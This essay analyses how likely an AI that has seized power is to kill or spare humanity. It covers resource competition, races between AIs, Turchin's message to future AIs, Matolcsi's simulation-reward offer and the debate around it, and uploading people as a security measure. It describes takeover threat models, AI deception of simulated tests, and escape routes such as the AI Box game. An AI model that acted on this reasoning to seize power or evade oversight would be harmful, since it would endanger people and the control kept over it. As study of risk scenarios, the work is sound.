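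Greenblatt's estimates have changed. In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, a participant who appears to be Greenblatt first gave a 50% chance that an AI would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover. Later in the discussion he said that a third felt closer to right, and he eventually edited the comment to suggest 20%. After publishing his notes for Redwood Research, he became somewhat more pessimistic about industrial expansion. Changes this large are reasonable for guesses on this subject, but they mean that a ten- or twenty-point gap between two people's estimates carries little information.

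The gap between 50% and 89% is large enough to reflect a real disagreement, and much of it could come from different views of how often an AI would take power without killing many people. The assumption that reproduces Levin's 89% excludes such takeovers. If a quarter of takeovers were as bloodless as a typical coup, and people then also survived the industrial expansion, expected deaths would fall to about 67%. If half went this way, the figure would be about 45%, slightly below Greenblatt's 50%.

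## Competition for resources

Greenblatt expects industrial expansion to wipe out humanity more often than the takeover itself does. People who die this way may never have threatened the AI. They die because it wants something they have, or because it will not slow down for them. The debate often runs together three separate claims about resources:

1. Human bodies and the rest of the biosphere are useful material.
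2. Living people occupy land and use energy that the AI wants.
3. An AI that is racing other AIs cannot afford the delay of sparing people.

In his best-known line on the subject, Yudkowsky describes people only as material, made of "atoms which it can use for something else". An AI that wanted those atoms would not be competing with people, just as a logger does not compete with trees.

The material is also worth little to an AI that has reached space. Soares roughly estimates that burning the biosphere would release about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on Earth. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the sunlight reaching Earth at 2 × 10¹⁷ watts and the Sun's total output at 4 × 10²⁶ watts. By that estimate, burning the biosphere would release about 1.7 × 10²³ joules, which the Sun emits in less than half a millisecond. An AI still confined to Earth would value this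 energy more, because it equals about 450 years of humanity's present energy use. But Christiano, in the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, calls the speed-up from burning the biosphere a rounding error compared with the time an AI would lose by keeping Earth livable.

People and machines already compete for land and energy to a small extent. Meta is building a data centre in Louisiana that will draw 2.3 gigawatts, twice what New Orleans uses on its hottest days (Nolan, 2025, *AI Is Going to Kill Everyone You Love. The Surprise Is How*). On a much larger scale, the main problem would be heat, because nearly all the energy industry uses ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, model how persistent exponential growth in energy use would warm an Earth-like planet until it became uninhabitable.

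*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses American data on what each industry buys from the others to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. It finds that physical output could double about once a year, even with 2017 production methods. If energy use also doubled every year, it would take about eleven years to rise from today's level to a tenth of the sunlight striking Earth. If that energy came from a source that adds heat to the planet, such as nuclear power, it would warm Earth by roughly 10°C, before counting any feedbacks.

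An AI could avoid most of this conflict by building elsewhere. Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025) quotes Smith's suggestion that people should speed up the development of space for this reason, because space is far less hostile to robots and computers than to humans. One commenter under Soares's post thought that Mercury would supply enough material for a Dyson sphere, so taking Earth apart might not be worth the effort. Another replied that an AI using more planets could build more self-copying probes at the start and so expand faster. Both could be right, in which case Earth would have some value to the AI, mainly because using it would save time.

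### The price of a month

Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year, and Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month. For an AI that plans to spread through the universe, the main loss would be the galaxies that become unreachable during the delay.

Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so even light that leaves Earth today can only ever reach galaxies within about 16.5 billion light years. The radius of this reachable region shrinks by about one light year every year. Since volume depends on the cube of the radius, the share lost each year is

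**3 ÷ 16.5 billion ≈ 1 part in 5.5 billion**

Ord rounds this to one part in five billion. An AI that delays by a month therefore loses about one part in 60 billion of everything it could reach, or on average a quarter of one galaxy out of 20 billion. An AI with slower spacecraft could reach fewer galaxies, but Ord finds that the share lost is nearly the same at any speed from 2% to 100% of the speed of light.

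| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost | Would care worth a billionth cover it? | Would care worth a trillionth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | Yes | Yes |
| One month | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | Yes | No |
| One year | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Yes | No |
| Ten years | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | No | No |

With care worth a billionth, the AI would be willing to wait up to five years, sixty times as long as a one-month delay. With care worth a trillionth, it would wait less than two days. So the trillionth often used in this debate is too little to save Earth if Christiano is right about the delay. He says the delay would be only hours or days on views like those of Soares and Yudkowsky, which he finds implausible. In that case, even a trillionth could be enough. The people most convinced that an AI would kill everyone should therefore also expect sparing Earth to require the smallest sacrifice from the AI.

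An AI would lose far more resources by delaying its expansion into space than by leaving humans sunlight. Yudkowsky's estimate in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* compares the sunlight Earth needs with the output of one star, but the reachable universe gives off about 10²⁰ times as much power as the Sun, according to Ord's figures. An AI that expected to use all of that power would lose less than a billionth as much by leaving people the entire solar system forever as by delaying its expansion for a month.

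An AI without competitors might not count a month's delay as a loss. Ord notes that a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes a civilisation's spacecraft faster by one part in five billion, or raises its chance of surviving until launch by as much. In *The Precipice* (2020), he uses the same figure to argue against rushing into space. If the AI was going to spend a few months testing its probes anyway, it could keep Earth livable during that time and give up almost nothing.

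In these calculations, an AI's care for people is the share of its resources it would give up for them. The result can be very different for an AI that places a fixed value on people. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research imagined an AI that would lose one point for each human it killed and gain 1,000 points for each star it used. The commenter thought it would slow its expansion to avoid killing eight billion people. Those people would be worth as much to it as eight million stars. But the reachable universe contains at least 10²¹ stars, and each year of delay would put about 200 billion of them out of reach, so the AI would wait at most 21 minutes to save everyone.

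### When AIs race one another

A delay that hardly matters to AIs as a group can be a large loss for one of them. Suppose two equally strong AIs own all the world's industry, and one delays expanding for a month to keep Earth livable while the other does not. The cautious AI's loss depends on how fast industry is growing.

| Time in which industry doubles | Cautious AI's output compared with its competitor's | Its share of their combined output |
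|---|---|---|
| Three years | 98% | 49.5% |
| One year | 94% | 48.6% |
| One month | 50% | 33% |
| One week | 5% | 5% |

Robot production currently doubles about every three years, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* At Binder's rate of one doubling a year, the cautious AI's share falls by about 1.4 percentage points. This loss is almost a billion times the one part in 60 billion that the two AIs would lose together if both waited.

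The damage could be greater in space. If two fleets of probes leave the solar system a month apart and travel at the same speed, the earlier fleet reaches every galaxy at least a month before the later one. Its lead grows with distance because space is expanding, and the later fleet can never reach some of the farthest galaxies. If arriving first is enough to hold a galaxy, the AI that waited would get almost nothing outside the solar system.

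The cautious AI also risks losing a war, because its competitor will have more factories and weapons. If it values human survival at a billionth of everything it could control, it will not wait when waiting raises its chance of total defeat by more than one in a billion. People can therefore become a security risk without doing anything, because slowing down for them makes the AI more likely to be defeated.

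One AI delaying its expansion might not be enough to save humans. Greenblatt notes that if even some AIs want to expand quickly, the expansion will go ahead unless the AIs coordinate or the others fight to stop it. Two AIs might each care enough about people to prefer that both wait, yet each would go ahead because the other might.

Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, more likely than a wholly indifferent AI using people for their resources. AIs at war might refuse to slow down, and might also seize power stations, land or materials that people need to live. He estimates a 50% chance of billions of deaths from all causes, but does not say how much of that comes from races.

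*The Polarity Problem* argues that humanity would tend to be safer with several powerful AIs than with one. That may be true before a takeover, when AIs might stop one another from seizing power. But after AIs have seized power, competition gives them a reason to act quickly that a single AI would not have.

### Would the AIs make a deal?

AIs that can bargain should find it easy to agree to spare Earth, because they would lose so little from a month's delay if they all accepted it. Only one of them would have to care about people. Suppose ten AIs each own a tenth of everything, and one of them values human survival at a billionth of what it owns. It would give up as much as one part in ten billion of the total to save people, which is six times what all ten would lose by waiting a month. It could therefore compensate the other nine and still be better off. The same deal would work with up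 to sixty AIs of equal size.

A deal among the AIs would remove their reason to hurry, but it would help humanity only if at least one of them cared enough to ask for Earth to be spared. One commenter under Soares's post suggested that several AIs could agree to divide the universe and forget to include humans in the negotiations. Another compared the AIs to colonial powers, which constantly fought one another but still subjugated the people whose land they took.

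Even AIs that would all gain from a deal might not trust one another to keep it. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, since an AI that promised to wait a month could secretly keep building and gain an advantage. But the AIs could instead agree to limit how much heat each releases on Earth, and let everyone build as fast as they liked on Mercury or the Moon. An industry large enough to boil the oceans would emit a lot of infrared, so cheating would be hard to hide. The deal would be harder to reach if one AI had most of the rockets, because its competitors would lose more by moving off Earth, though that AI could offer to carry their equipment.

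Restraint would be less stable with more competitors. Binder argues that governments would struggle to prevent an industrial explosion, because any country that allowed it would soon be far richer than those that refused. Even if the United States and China both held back, they would still have to stop everyone else. His argument is weaker for AIs that have already taken power, because they would only have to accept a short delay rather than resist the temptation indefinitely, and there may be few enough of them that they could punish anyone who broke the agreement.

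The most dangerous time is probably before the AIs have had a chance to negotiate. They might not know one another's strength, and with a doubling time of a week, an AI that spent a month on talks could lose nearly everything. One commenter saw no clear reason why AIs would coordinate more easily with one another than with humans. If a single AI wins as quickly as Soares expects, it will then be free to spare any survivors. But a short race could be very intense, and an AI that paused to protect people would be less likely to win.

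### Impatient AIs

An AI without competitors can still be in a hurry because it prefers results now to results later. Even a weak preference is enough. If an AI values each year 1% less than the year before, a month's delay loses it about one part in 1,200 of everything it values. If human survival makes up a billionth of everything it values, that loss is more than 800,000 times larger than the value it places on human survival. Such an AI would accept a month's delay to keep humans alive only if it discounted the future by no more than about a millionth of a percent a year.

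Fear of defeat can have the same effect on a perfectly patient AI. Suppose that until it has spread to other stars, it has a 1% chance each year of losing everything, perhaps to a rival AI that has nothing to do with humans. Waiting a month for the sake of people on Earth then adds about a one in 1,200 chance of total loss. Such an AI would let people die to escape sooner, unless it could send some probes ahead while keeping Earth livable.

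Impatience can also protect people if the AI places a fixed value on their survival. The AI that gains 1,000 points for each star would wait only 21 minutes if it cared about the whole future. If it cared only about the next century, it could not reach other galaxies in time, so it could gain only about 1,000 points, nearly all from the Sun. Killing everyone would lose it eight billion points, so it would spare them.

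Greenblatt estimates a 20% chance that a small motivation to spare people would fail to protect them from industrial expansion. AIs might be impatient, race each other because they cannot coordinate, make mistakes, or never act on such a minor priority. He also estimates an 85% chance that the AI has such a motivation, so the chance that the motivation exists and is enough is 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70%. He then lowers the 20% to 15%, because some AIs would have a large motivation that could overcome these obstacles.

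The 20% figure looks too low for an AI that would give up only a billionth of its resources for humans, because even slight impatience or fear of defeat would outweigh so little care. It is easier to defend for an AI that would give up a ten-thousandth, which could justify a month's delay at a discount rate of about 0.1% a year. An AI unwilling to accept the full delay might still shelter a few thousand people while it made the rest of the planet unlivable. Expansion could kill most of humanity in this way without causing extinction, and Greenblatt gives about a 10% chance that it kills a large share of people but leaves some alive.

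Without payments from aliens or others, the starting figure is 35% instead of 85%. With the same 20% chance of failure, there is only a 28% chance that mild care exists and saves people from industrial expansion.

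## The AI's own reasons to leave humans alive

An AI might also expect to gain something by keeping people alive, even if it doesn't care about them at all. Let b be that expected gain, as a share of everything the AI could ever control. In the notation of the security argument, the AI spares people when

**c + b > p·L + r**

The right-hand side is about a hundredth for the insecure AI in the earlier example and about a trillionth for the secure AI, which can guard people at almost no risk. A gain worth a millionth would therefore be more than enough for the secure AI but ten thousand times too small for the insecure one.

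### People who keep the machines running

An AI that takes power before it has enough robots needs people to repair transformers, mine metals and make chips. If killing them would shut down its computers, b is close to 1, which far outweighs a one-in-a-hundred chance of being overthrown. Few other gains are nearly as large while the AI is still insecure.

Turchin (2021) wrote *Message to Any Future AI* for future AI systems to read, and in it he argues that they have their own reasons to leave humans alive. He mainly addresses a "young AI", which has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent. He argues that being switched off would be a billion times worse for such an AI than going without the atoms in human bodies, so its main motive for killing would be safety. But he argues that it would be safer building infrastructure that human weapons could not destroy than provoking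 resistance by mass killing. Until that infrastructure was ready, it could get what it wanted by trade, for example by selling people treatments for ageing.

The commitment problem may also keep trade from staying peaceful. If workers know that robots will replace them in two years and suspect that the AI will then kill them, their best chance to sabotage the AI is now.

Usefulness also directly protects only the people the AI needs. An AI that needs ten million engineers, miners and farmers has no use for the other 99.9% of humanity, although those ten million are unlikely to keep working for an AI that is killing their families.

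The usual argument that humans would still be worth employing once robots can do all the work relies on comparative advantage. Under this economic principle, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialise in what it gives up least to produce. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* replies that the principle assumes everyone's labour continues to exist. Horses could have kept pulling carts after the car arrived, but their work was not always worth the cost of feeding them.

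The same could happen to people. Suppose crops turn 1% of the sunlight falling on them into food. A human body running on 100 watts then needs 10,000 watts of sunlight. Solar panels with 20% efficiency could turn that sunlight into 2,000 watts of electricity. To be worth feeding, a person would have to be more useful to the AI than whatever it could run on those 2,000 watts. Turchin suggests that people might still sort rubbish, but concedes that nanotechnology could surely do it more efficiently.

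### Waiting before doing something irreversible

An AI that has no use for people now might keep them in case they become useful later. Turchin argues that sparing them preserves the AI's options, since it can still kill them later but can't undo killing everyone. Keeping people alive would also take little material. He allows ten tons of space habitat per person, or about 100 billion tons for everyone, which is roughly one part in 60 billion of Earth's mass.

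Suppose the AI sees a one-in-a-million chance that people will turn out to be useful, and that this would add a thousandth to everything it could achieve. Then b is a billionth. The secure AI would keep people alive for that, but the insecure AI would need b to be ten million times larger. Turchin thinks it safe to say that people are worth 1% of an AI's total resources, which would roughly match the risk the insecure AI faces, but he gives no calculation for this figure.

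The argument from irreversibility is much weaker for an insecure AI, because losing power to humans could also be irreversible. Turchin answers that the AI could make the risk from people as low as it liked, but only a secure AI could do that. As a secure AI grew more capable, it would become better at judging whether people would ever be useful. If it concluded that they wouldn't, it would lose this reason to keep them alive.

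The AI does not need to keep eight billion people alive to preserve its future options. A few thousand might be enough, or perhaps only DNA and recordings of brains. Turchin asks an AI that believes it must kill humanity to do so reversibly, by freezing people's brains or at least scanning them first.

He thinks his message has about a 1% chance of making an unsafe AI safer. He expects it to fail with an AI designed to ignore small chances of huge rewards, and to mostly fail with AIs at war with one another. A superintelligence would think of all his arguments without help, but he worries that a young AI might make its most important decisions before thinking of them.

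Turchin's message is harder to believe because of how he tries to stop other people from manipulating AIs in the same way. He declares that at least one of several statements is true, one being that he is a messenger from the owners of the simulation we live in. Anyone could publish the same claim with the opposite instructions, and whoever wrote the most alarming message could control an AI that obeyed such messages.

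### Selling people to aliens

Turchin suggests that an AI might keep some humans, or information about them, as something to trade with an alien AI or a benevolent one. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024), Soares thinks it possible that the AI would sell copies of people's brain states to aliens whose territory borders its own. He doesn't find this very comforting, because some buyers might give the copies a good life but others would want them for alien reasons. He still mainly advises people to expect "oblivion" after an intelligence explosion.

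*Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes a broadcast asking aliens to treat an AI better if it had treated its creators well, and promising that humans would do the same for AIs that aliens had built. Even if no alien received the broadcast, its text could end up in an AI's training data and lead the AI to take more seriously the possibility that aliens would treat it better if it treated humans well.

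Matolcsi reasons that the nearest aliens expanding through space are probably at least 100 million light years away, since otherwise they would already have conquered Earth. If they and the AI both expanded at close to the speed of light, they could not meet to make a sale for at least 50 million years.

The AI would not need to keep people alive in the meantime. It could keep recordings of their brains, which cannot sabotage anything while nobody runs them. It might have to spare people until it could build enough scanners, but after that a sale would protect them only if buyers paid extra for a living population. The broadcast's rule would protect people more than their value as data would, because it would reward the AI for how it had treated them.

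### An offer from humans who succeeded

Payment could also come from humans, in a world where they had kept control of AI. Rolf Nelson proposed an early version of this idea on a message board in 2007. He promised that a friendly AI would simulate dangerous ones and switch off any that destroyed humanity. Matolcsi offers a reward instead. His proposal works as follows:

1. Humans build a superintelligence that shares their aims, and spread through a large part of the universe.
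2. They simulate many civilisations that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations are good enough that an AI which has only just taken power cannot tell that it is inside one.
3. They watch what each AI does next. To pass, it must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must also change its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
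4. An AI that passes receives ten planets in the real universe. One that fails can expect a server to run on at best.

An AI that takes power in the real world has to consider that it might be in one of these tests. If it spares people, it gives up one planet if the world is real and gains ten if the world is a simulation. On those figures, an AI that only wants more paperclips should spare people if it thinks there is more than a one in eleven chance that it is being tested.

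The AI has to change its code before it can work out whether it is in a simulation. Otherwise it could behave well until it was confident the world was real, then kill everyone.

Matolcsi would reduce the ten planets in proportion to the number of people the AI killed while taking power. He would still give it two if it permanently left some human population alive and free. He would also give it two if it killed everyone physically but ran them as uploads with experiences like those of the original people. He would add another ten for improvements to Earth that its inhabitants did not really object to.

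These terms accept that the AI has a legitimate security motive. An AI that let people build a rival would fail Matolcsi's test, but he asks it to prevent this with as little interference as possible, for instance by taking away people's advanced chips. The promise also rules out killing people later if the gentler methods fail. A secure AI could easily accept that condition, but an insecure one would be giving up its last resort.

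### Soares's objections

Soares doubts that humans succeed in enough worlds. His argument uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which chance events split the world into branches. Someone might give humanity a 20% chance of success only because they don't know a result that is already almost settled, so the share of branches in which humanity succeeds could be far below 20%. If success required 75 fair coin tosses to all land the right way, only about one branch in 4 × 10²² would succeed. The people in that branch could give up everything they owned and still struggle to buy one star for each failed branch.

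Matolcsi replied that the humans making the offer need not come from branches that split off today, since a human civilisation that took a different path 200 years ago could make the same offer. Greenblatt argued that Soares's own birth depended on a tiny accident, so if his work lowers the chance of takeover by even one in ten billion, a single accident can change humanity's prospects by vastly more than Soares's figure seems to allow. Soares answered that the 75 tosses were not an estimate but the point at which humans could no longer offer a star. He agreed that 75 such accidents could very likely have changed the outcome if they had happened 50 years ago, but said that humans in branches that split off earlier would have many more failed worlds to rescue and less reason to care about ours in particular.

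Greenblatt suggested that other species could share the burden through something like insurance. For example, three planets might each have an independent 50% chance of losing control to an AI. Before knowing the outcome, their inhabitants all agree that any planet that keeps control will give up a thousandth of its resources to save the others. If that is enough to persuade the AIs to spare the others, everyone survives unless all three planets lose control, which has a one in eight chance of happening. Soares compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a tumour the size of a grapefruit who wants to join a health insurance pool. Competent civilisations would have little reason to admit humanity, and the incompetent ones might all fail together.

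Soares also doubted that humans in another branch could work out which AIs to compensate, since they would have to guess whether a failed world's AI wanted paperclips, gold obelisks or almost anything else. Matolcsi offered him a $100 bet on one of these points, with outside judges. While they were settling the terms, Soares conceded that part of his argument was wrong, because the simulators could wait for real alien species that were about to lose control and use their AIs as the sample. He still thinks the simulation adds nothing, because aliens willing to give two stars to an AI that had given one to its makers could visit it and buy the makers.

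He also objects that successful humans would have better uses for their resources. He guesses that one big universe would be more than twice as much fun as two small ones. Matolcsi replied that not all of humanity has to agree, because people who remember fearing for their families could use their own share of the resources. Wei Dai, another commenter, thought that a promise to do so would bind nobody, much as an adult ignores a childhood vow to spend all his money on comics. Matolcsi thought an adult probably would honour a vow to spend a hundred-millionth of his money that way. Matolcsi later softened his own promise, saying he would support the plan if no serious new objection appears.

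Finally, Soares sees no particular reason to expect that whoever runs a simulation would reward an AI for being nice to humans. Matolcsi answers that descendants of humanity are among the most likely to simulate this moment in history, and that his post is evidence that some humans would want to reward such an AI. Lucius Bushnaq counters that an AI that had won could also run simulations, to reassure its earlier self that it was free to do as it liked. Matolcsi thinks humans would offer more than that AI would. Running the simulations takes few resources compared with the reward, and many people would give up ten distant planets to save Earth, but an AI that values all planets equally would not.

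### How much risk the offer could cover

Ten planets would be far too little. Even if a planet were worth as much as a star, ten would be at most one part in 10²⁰ of what the AI could win. The AI's larger loss may come from delaying its expansion. Matolcsi puts this at no more than one part in 100 million for a year's delay, a higher figure than Ord's because aliens might claim territory in the meantime. Matolcsi would increase the offer to cover the delay, and thinks enough people would contribute to reach about one part in ten million of humanity's resources.

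For an AI that wants as many resources as possible, the number of simulations makes no difference if the total payment is fixed. A million tests that pay ten planets each are worth the same to it as one test that pays ten million. What matters is how much humans pay in the worlds where they succeed, compared with what the AI risks in the worlds where it wins. If humans succeed in a share h of worlds and pay a share R of their resources, and the delay loses the AI a share d, the largest risk of total loss that it will accept is

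**p = R × h ÷ (1 − h) − d**

The table uses Matolcsi's upper figure for a year's delay.

| Share of resources humans pay | Risk covered if humans succeed in half of worlds | Risk covered if they succeed in a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Ten planets | None | None |
| One part in ten million | 1 in 11 million | 1 in 900 million |
| One part in a million | About 1 in a million | About 1 in 10 million |
| 1% | About 1 in 100 | About 1 in 900 |

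Matolcsi expects humans to give the AI one part in ten million of everything they own. That would offset the secure AI's one-in-100-million risk from leaving people free if humans succeeded in half of worlds, but not if they succeeded in only a tenth. To persuade the insecure AI even to keep people under guard, humans would have to give at least 1% of everything they owned, which is 100,000 times as much.

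He accepts this limit. He thinks an AI would have no reason to attack Papua New Guinea, but would use nuclear weapons on the United States if that brought it closer to taking over the world. Greenblatt likewise expects that changing an AI's plans for the takeover itself would require much more than one part in ten million. He adds that a young AI may not yet be able to predict what distant humans would offer in return. Habryka thinks much of the downside of sparing people, for the AI, is the risk to its victory.

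The offer is far more powerful if the AI mainly wants to survive. Matolcsi would give such an AI a 50% chance of survival for sparing people and at most 25% for harming them. If sparing people in the real world carried a 1% risk that they would destroy the AI, it would still do better to spare them as long as it saw more than about a 4% chance that it was in a simulation. The number of simulations does matter for this AI, because each one makes it more likely that the AI is being tested. Turchin expects young AIs to be the easiest to simulate and so the most likely to be tested, which would make the offer most persuasive when people are in the most danger.

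Soares calls this a threat and thinks a sensible AI would ignore it. Matolcsi denies that it is a threat, because he would make sure that every AI he created was better off for having existed. Greenblatt worries that an AI that gave in to such offers would give in to everyone else's too, and that other simulators might demand something unrelated to people. Matolcsi agrees that this makes his hopes for such an AI less likely to work out, but he still thinks humans might reach it first.

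An AI that refuses the full offer may still accept the smaller one. Suppose humans succeed in half of worlds, offer one part in ten million for leaving people alone, and keep Matolcsi's ratio of ten to two between the full and smaller offers. An AI that sees a one-in-a-million risk in leaving people alone will refuse the full offer. But if it thought uploads were safe enough, it would kill people's bodies and run them as uploads in return for one part in 50 million.

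## Uploading or simulating people as a way to keep them without the risk

An AI that wants people to survive but fears what they could do might keep their minds on a computer it owns and dispose of their bodies. Those minds would have no hands, weapons or laboratories. Some commenters on Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research thought an AI would prefer this to keeping humans biologically alive.

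The AI could store a scan of each person's brain that is detailed enough to run later. A stored scan would not think or feel anything. The AI could also run the scan as an upload, an emulation of that person's brain, in a closed simulated world with other uploads. Or it could let people keep their bodies but confine them to a sealed habitat, where it controls the exits and everything outside.

An AI could also simulate human-like minds without scanning anybody. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call a model an emulation only if it reproduces the processes inside a brain, and a simulation if it just matches what the brain does. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which would probably make up a childhood memory if asked about one the diary leaves out. An AI could build such imitations at any time from people's messages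 and photographs, but they would be new simulated humans, so building them would not preserve anyone who is alive now.

### From a brain to a running upload

Brain emulation involves recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure, and building a working model that has a body to control. Researchers can record activity only in a living brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with enough detail to tell them apart, and they expect this to remain extremely difficult in mammals.

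Mapping a brain's neurons destroys the brain. Technicians preserve it with chemicals, remove it and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, then image the slices with electron microscopes. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. An AI that used this method to upload people would have to kill their bodies.

The largest piece of human brain anyone has mapped in this way is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole brain. Researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Images of an entire human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes before compression, enough to fill at least two billion one-terabyte disks.

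The work is also slow. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* reports a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging one mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years. The imaging would cost $200–300 million, and human checking another $7–21 billion. AI has since made checking much cheaper, and Zanichelli and colleagues think that with the newest methods it costs about as much as imaging. But imaging a human brain would produce at least 2,000 times as much data as imaging a mouse brain, so at the Wellcome Trust's rate, imaging one human brain would take at least 200,000 microscope-years.

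Even a complete map of a brain would not be enough to simulate it. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, point out that synapses which look alike can behave differently. They propose training a system to use detailed images that also show molecules to predict how a synapse or neuron will respond. Training would require many tissue samples whose responses researchers had measured before imaging, and no suitable collection exists. Once trained, the system could work on brains whose activity had never been recorded, so an AI might train it on animals and a few people, then use it on everyone else.

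A simulated fruit fly shows how much behaviour a brain's wiring can produce without training. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, turned a map of one fly's brain and nerve cord into a network of 172,433 simulated neurons and connected it to a simulated body without training it. The fly walked around obstacles and reached 95% of 32 odour sources. When they shuffled the wiring but kept each neuron's number of connections, it reached only 18%, so much of the ability came from the exact pattern of connections. The ability also depended on a body with working senses, since the fly reached only 2% when they switched off its senses and replayed the successful fly's leg commands.

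The same simulated fly also had serious faults. Only seven of the 15 pathways that Minnick and colleagues tested worked correctly without adjustment. A signal to escape did not reach the motor neuron for take-off until they added an electrical connection that the map had left out. Odours activated 68% of the neurons in one group, compared with 5–10% in a real fly. The researchers corrected this by cutting one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength. Similar faults in a human emulation could leave it unable to remember anything or cause constant seizures.

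At the other extreme, researchers can already simulate a network as large as a human brain if it doesn't have to match a particular person's. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of a Chinese supercomputer. They used MRI data to estimate how strongly small regions connect, and filled in the individual synapses at random. These synapses never changed, so the network could not learn. They also saved a great deal of memory by regenerating each random connection when needed instead of storing it. An emulation of a particular person could not do this, because it has to preserve that person's own connections.

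*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) places a digital copy of a primate's wiring about ten years away. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that emulating a human brain will take a few decades. An AI able to take over the world might do the research much faster, but it would still have to build the scanners.

### Computing, matter and delay

Estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a human differ by a factor of several hundred. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, put the human brain at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a mouse brain takes 0.3 to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. If human neurons needed the same, emulating one person would take 2.6 × 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and one to three petabytes of memory.

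Uploading people would not save energy on today's chips. Estimates of the power needed to run each upload on H100s range from about three kilowatts to about a megawatt, compared with 100 watts for a human body. An AI that was still short of chips and electricity would have good reason not to run uploads.

Far better hardware would reverse this. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes took 10³⁵ operations a second per kilogram as a plausible lower bound on what computers could eventually achieve, and supposed that a person needs 100 times their own weight in matter to live in minimal comfort. The matter needed to keep one person alive biologically could then perform about 10³⁹ operations a second, enough to run 10²⁴ uploads at 10¹⁵ operations a second each. The commenter concluded that people would not survive a takeover in their bodies.

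That follows only if the AI cares about absolute amounts. At the commenter's figure of 8,000 kilograms per person, eight billion people would use about three parts in 10¹⁷ of the Sun's mass. That would make almost no difference to an AI that sets aside a fixed share of its resources for humans.

Greenblatt's estimates for keeping people alive are larger because they include delay. Preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, and keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth, with physical shelters somewhere in between. A trillionth would mean a delay of about two days, and the AI would have to scan 46,000 people a second to scan everyone in that time. But the delay could be shorter than the scanning. Greenblatt suggests that an AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, and pause only while it moved people into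 them. It could do the same with scanners.

In the comments, he describes the delays for shelters and for uploads as comparable. If so, a patient AI saves very little by uploading people instead of sheltering them. The thousandfold difference between a billionth and a trillionth comes mostly from preserving the whole planet rather than only the people. An AI that had the means to shelter people but still chose to upload them would need another reason, most obviously security.

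### What people could still do

| | Build a rival AI | Sabotage | Use resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sealed habitat** | Possible if they can obtain or make computers | They can damage the habitat and try to break out | Space, food and power, plus a delay while people move in |
| **Running uploads** | Possible if their world gives them enough computing | They need a software flaw or outside help to reach anything real | Computers and power, plus a delay for scanning |
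| **Stored scans** | Impossible unless someone runs them | Impossible unless someone runs them | Storage, plus a delay for scanning |

Stored scans of people are as harmless as any other file. A thief could steal and run them, but an intruder capable of that would already be a greater danger to the AI than the people in the scans. The AI could also wait thousands of years before deciding whether to run them. Greenblatt agrees with a commenter that being scanned and never run amounts to death. He expects that an AI that had made the scans would run at least some of them if it had any motive to, because running them would take so few resources.

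Uploads could think faster than biological people and copy themselves. In *AI 2027*, the AI that takes over has many copies and thinks about 200 times as fast as humans. Uploads with enough hardware could do the same, and ten years at that speed would give them 2,000 subjective years to look for a way out.

Whether the uploads could build a rival AI inside their world depends mainly on how much computing they could use for it. Even at the lowest estimate, eight billion uploads need 8 × 10²⁴ operations a second just to think. If they could divert 1% of this, they would need about 21 minutes to perform 10²⁶ operations, roughly enough to train a leading model of 2026. If their world had no computers and each of them did one calculation a second by hand, the same work would take 400 million years. The AI owns the hardware, so it can set the limit anywhere in this range. It could let people have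 simulated computers that run games and send messages but stop working above a fixed number of operations.

The owner would also have forms of control that no prison guard has. It could pause every upload while it investigated something suspicious, or run them at a hundredth of normal speed, so that they lived one year for every century outside. It could record the activity of every simulated neuron. It would have to interpret those recordings to learn what people were planning, but a superintelligence would be better placed to do that than any human jailer.

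A rival AI inside the simulation could do no harm outside unless it escaped. It might exploit a flaw in the software that runs the simulated world, or persuade the AI outside to release it. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention the AI Box experiment, a game in which one person plays an AI and tries to talk another, the guard, into letting it out. Some guards have given in, although they only had to refuse. With uploads, the guard would be a superintelligence, which should be harder to persuade and could avoid listening altogether.

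An AI would be safer if it avoided contact with the people it uploaded, but then nobody would protect them from one another. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that digitises everyone, puts them in a simulated environment and leaves them alone. The first people to master the environment then become permanent dictators. The AI would still be safe as long as the dictators had no connection to the world outside the simulation.

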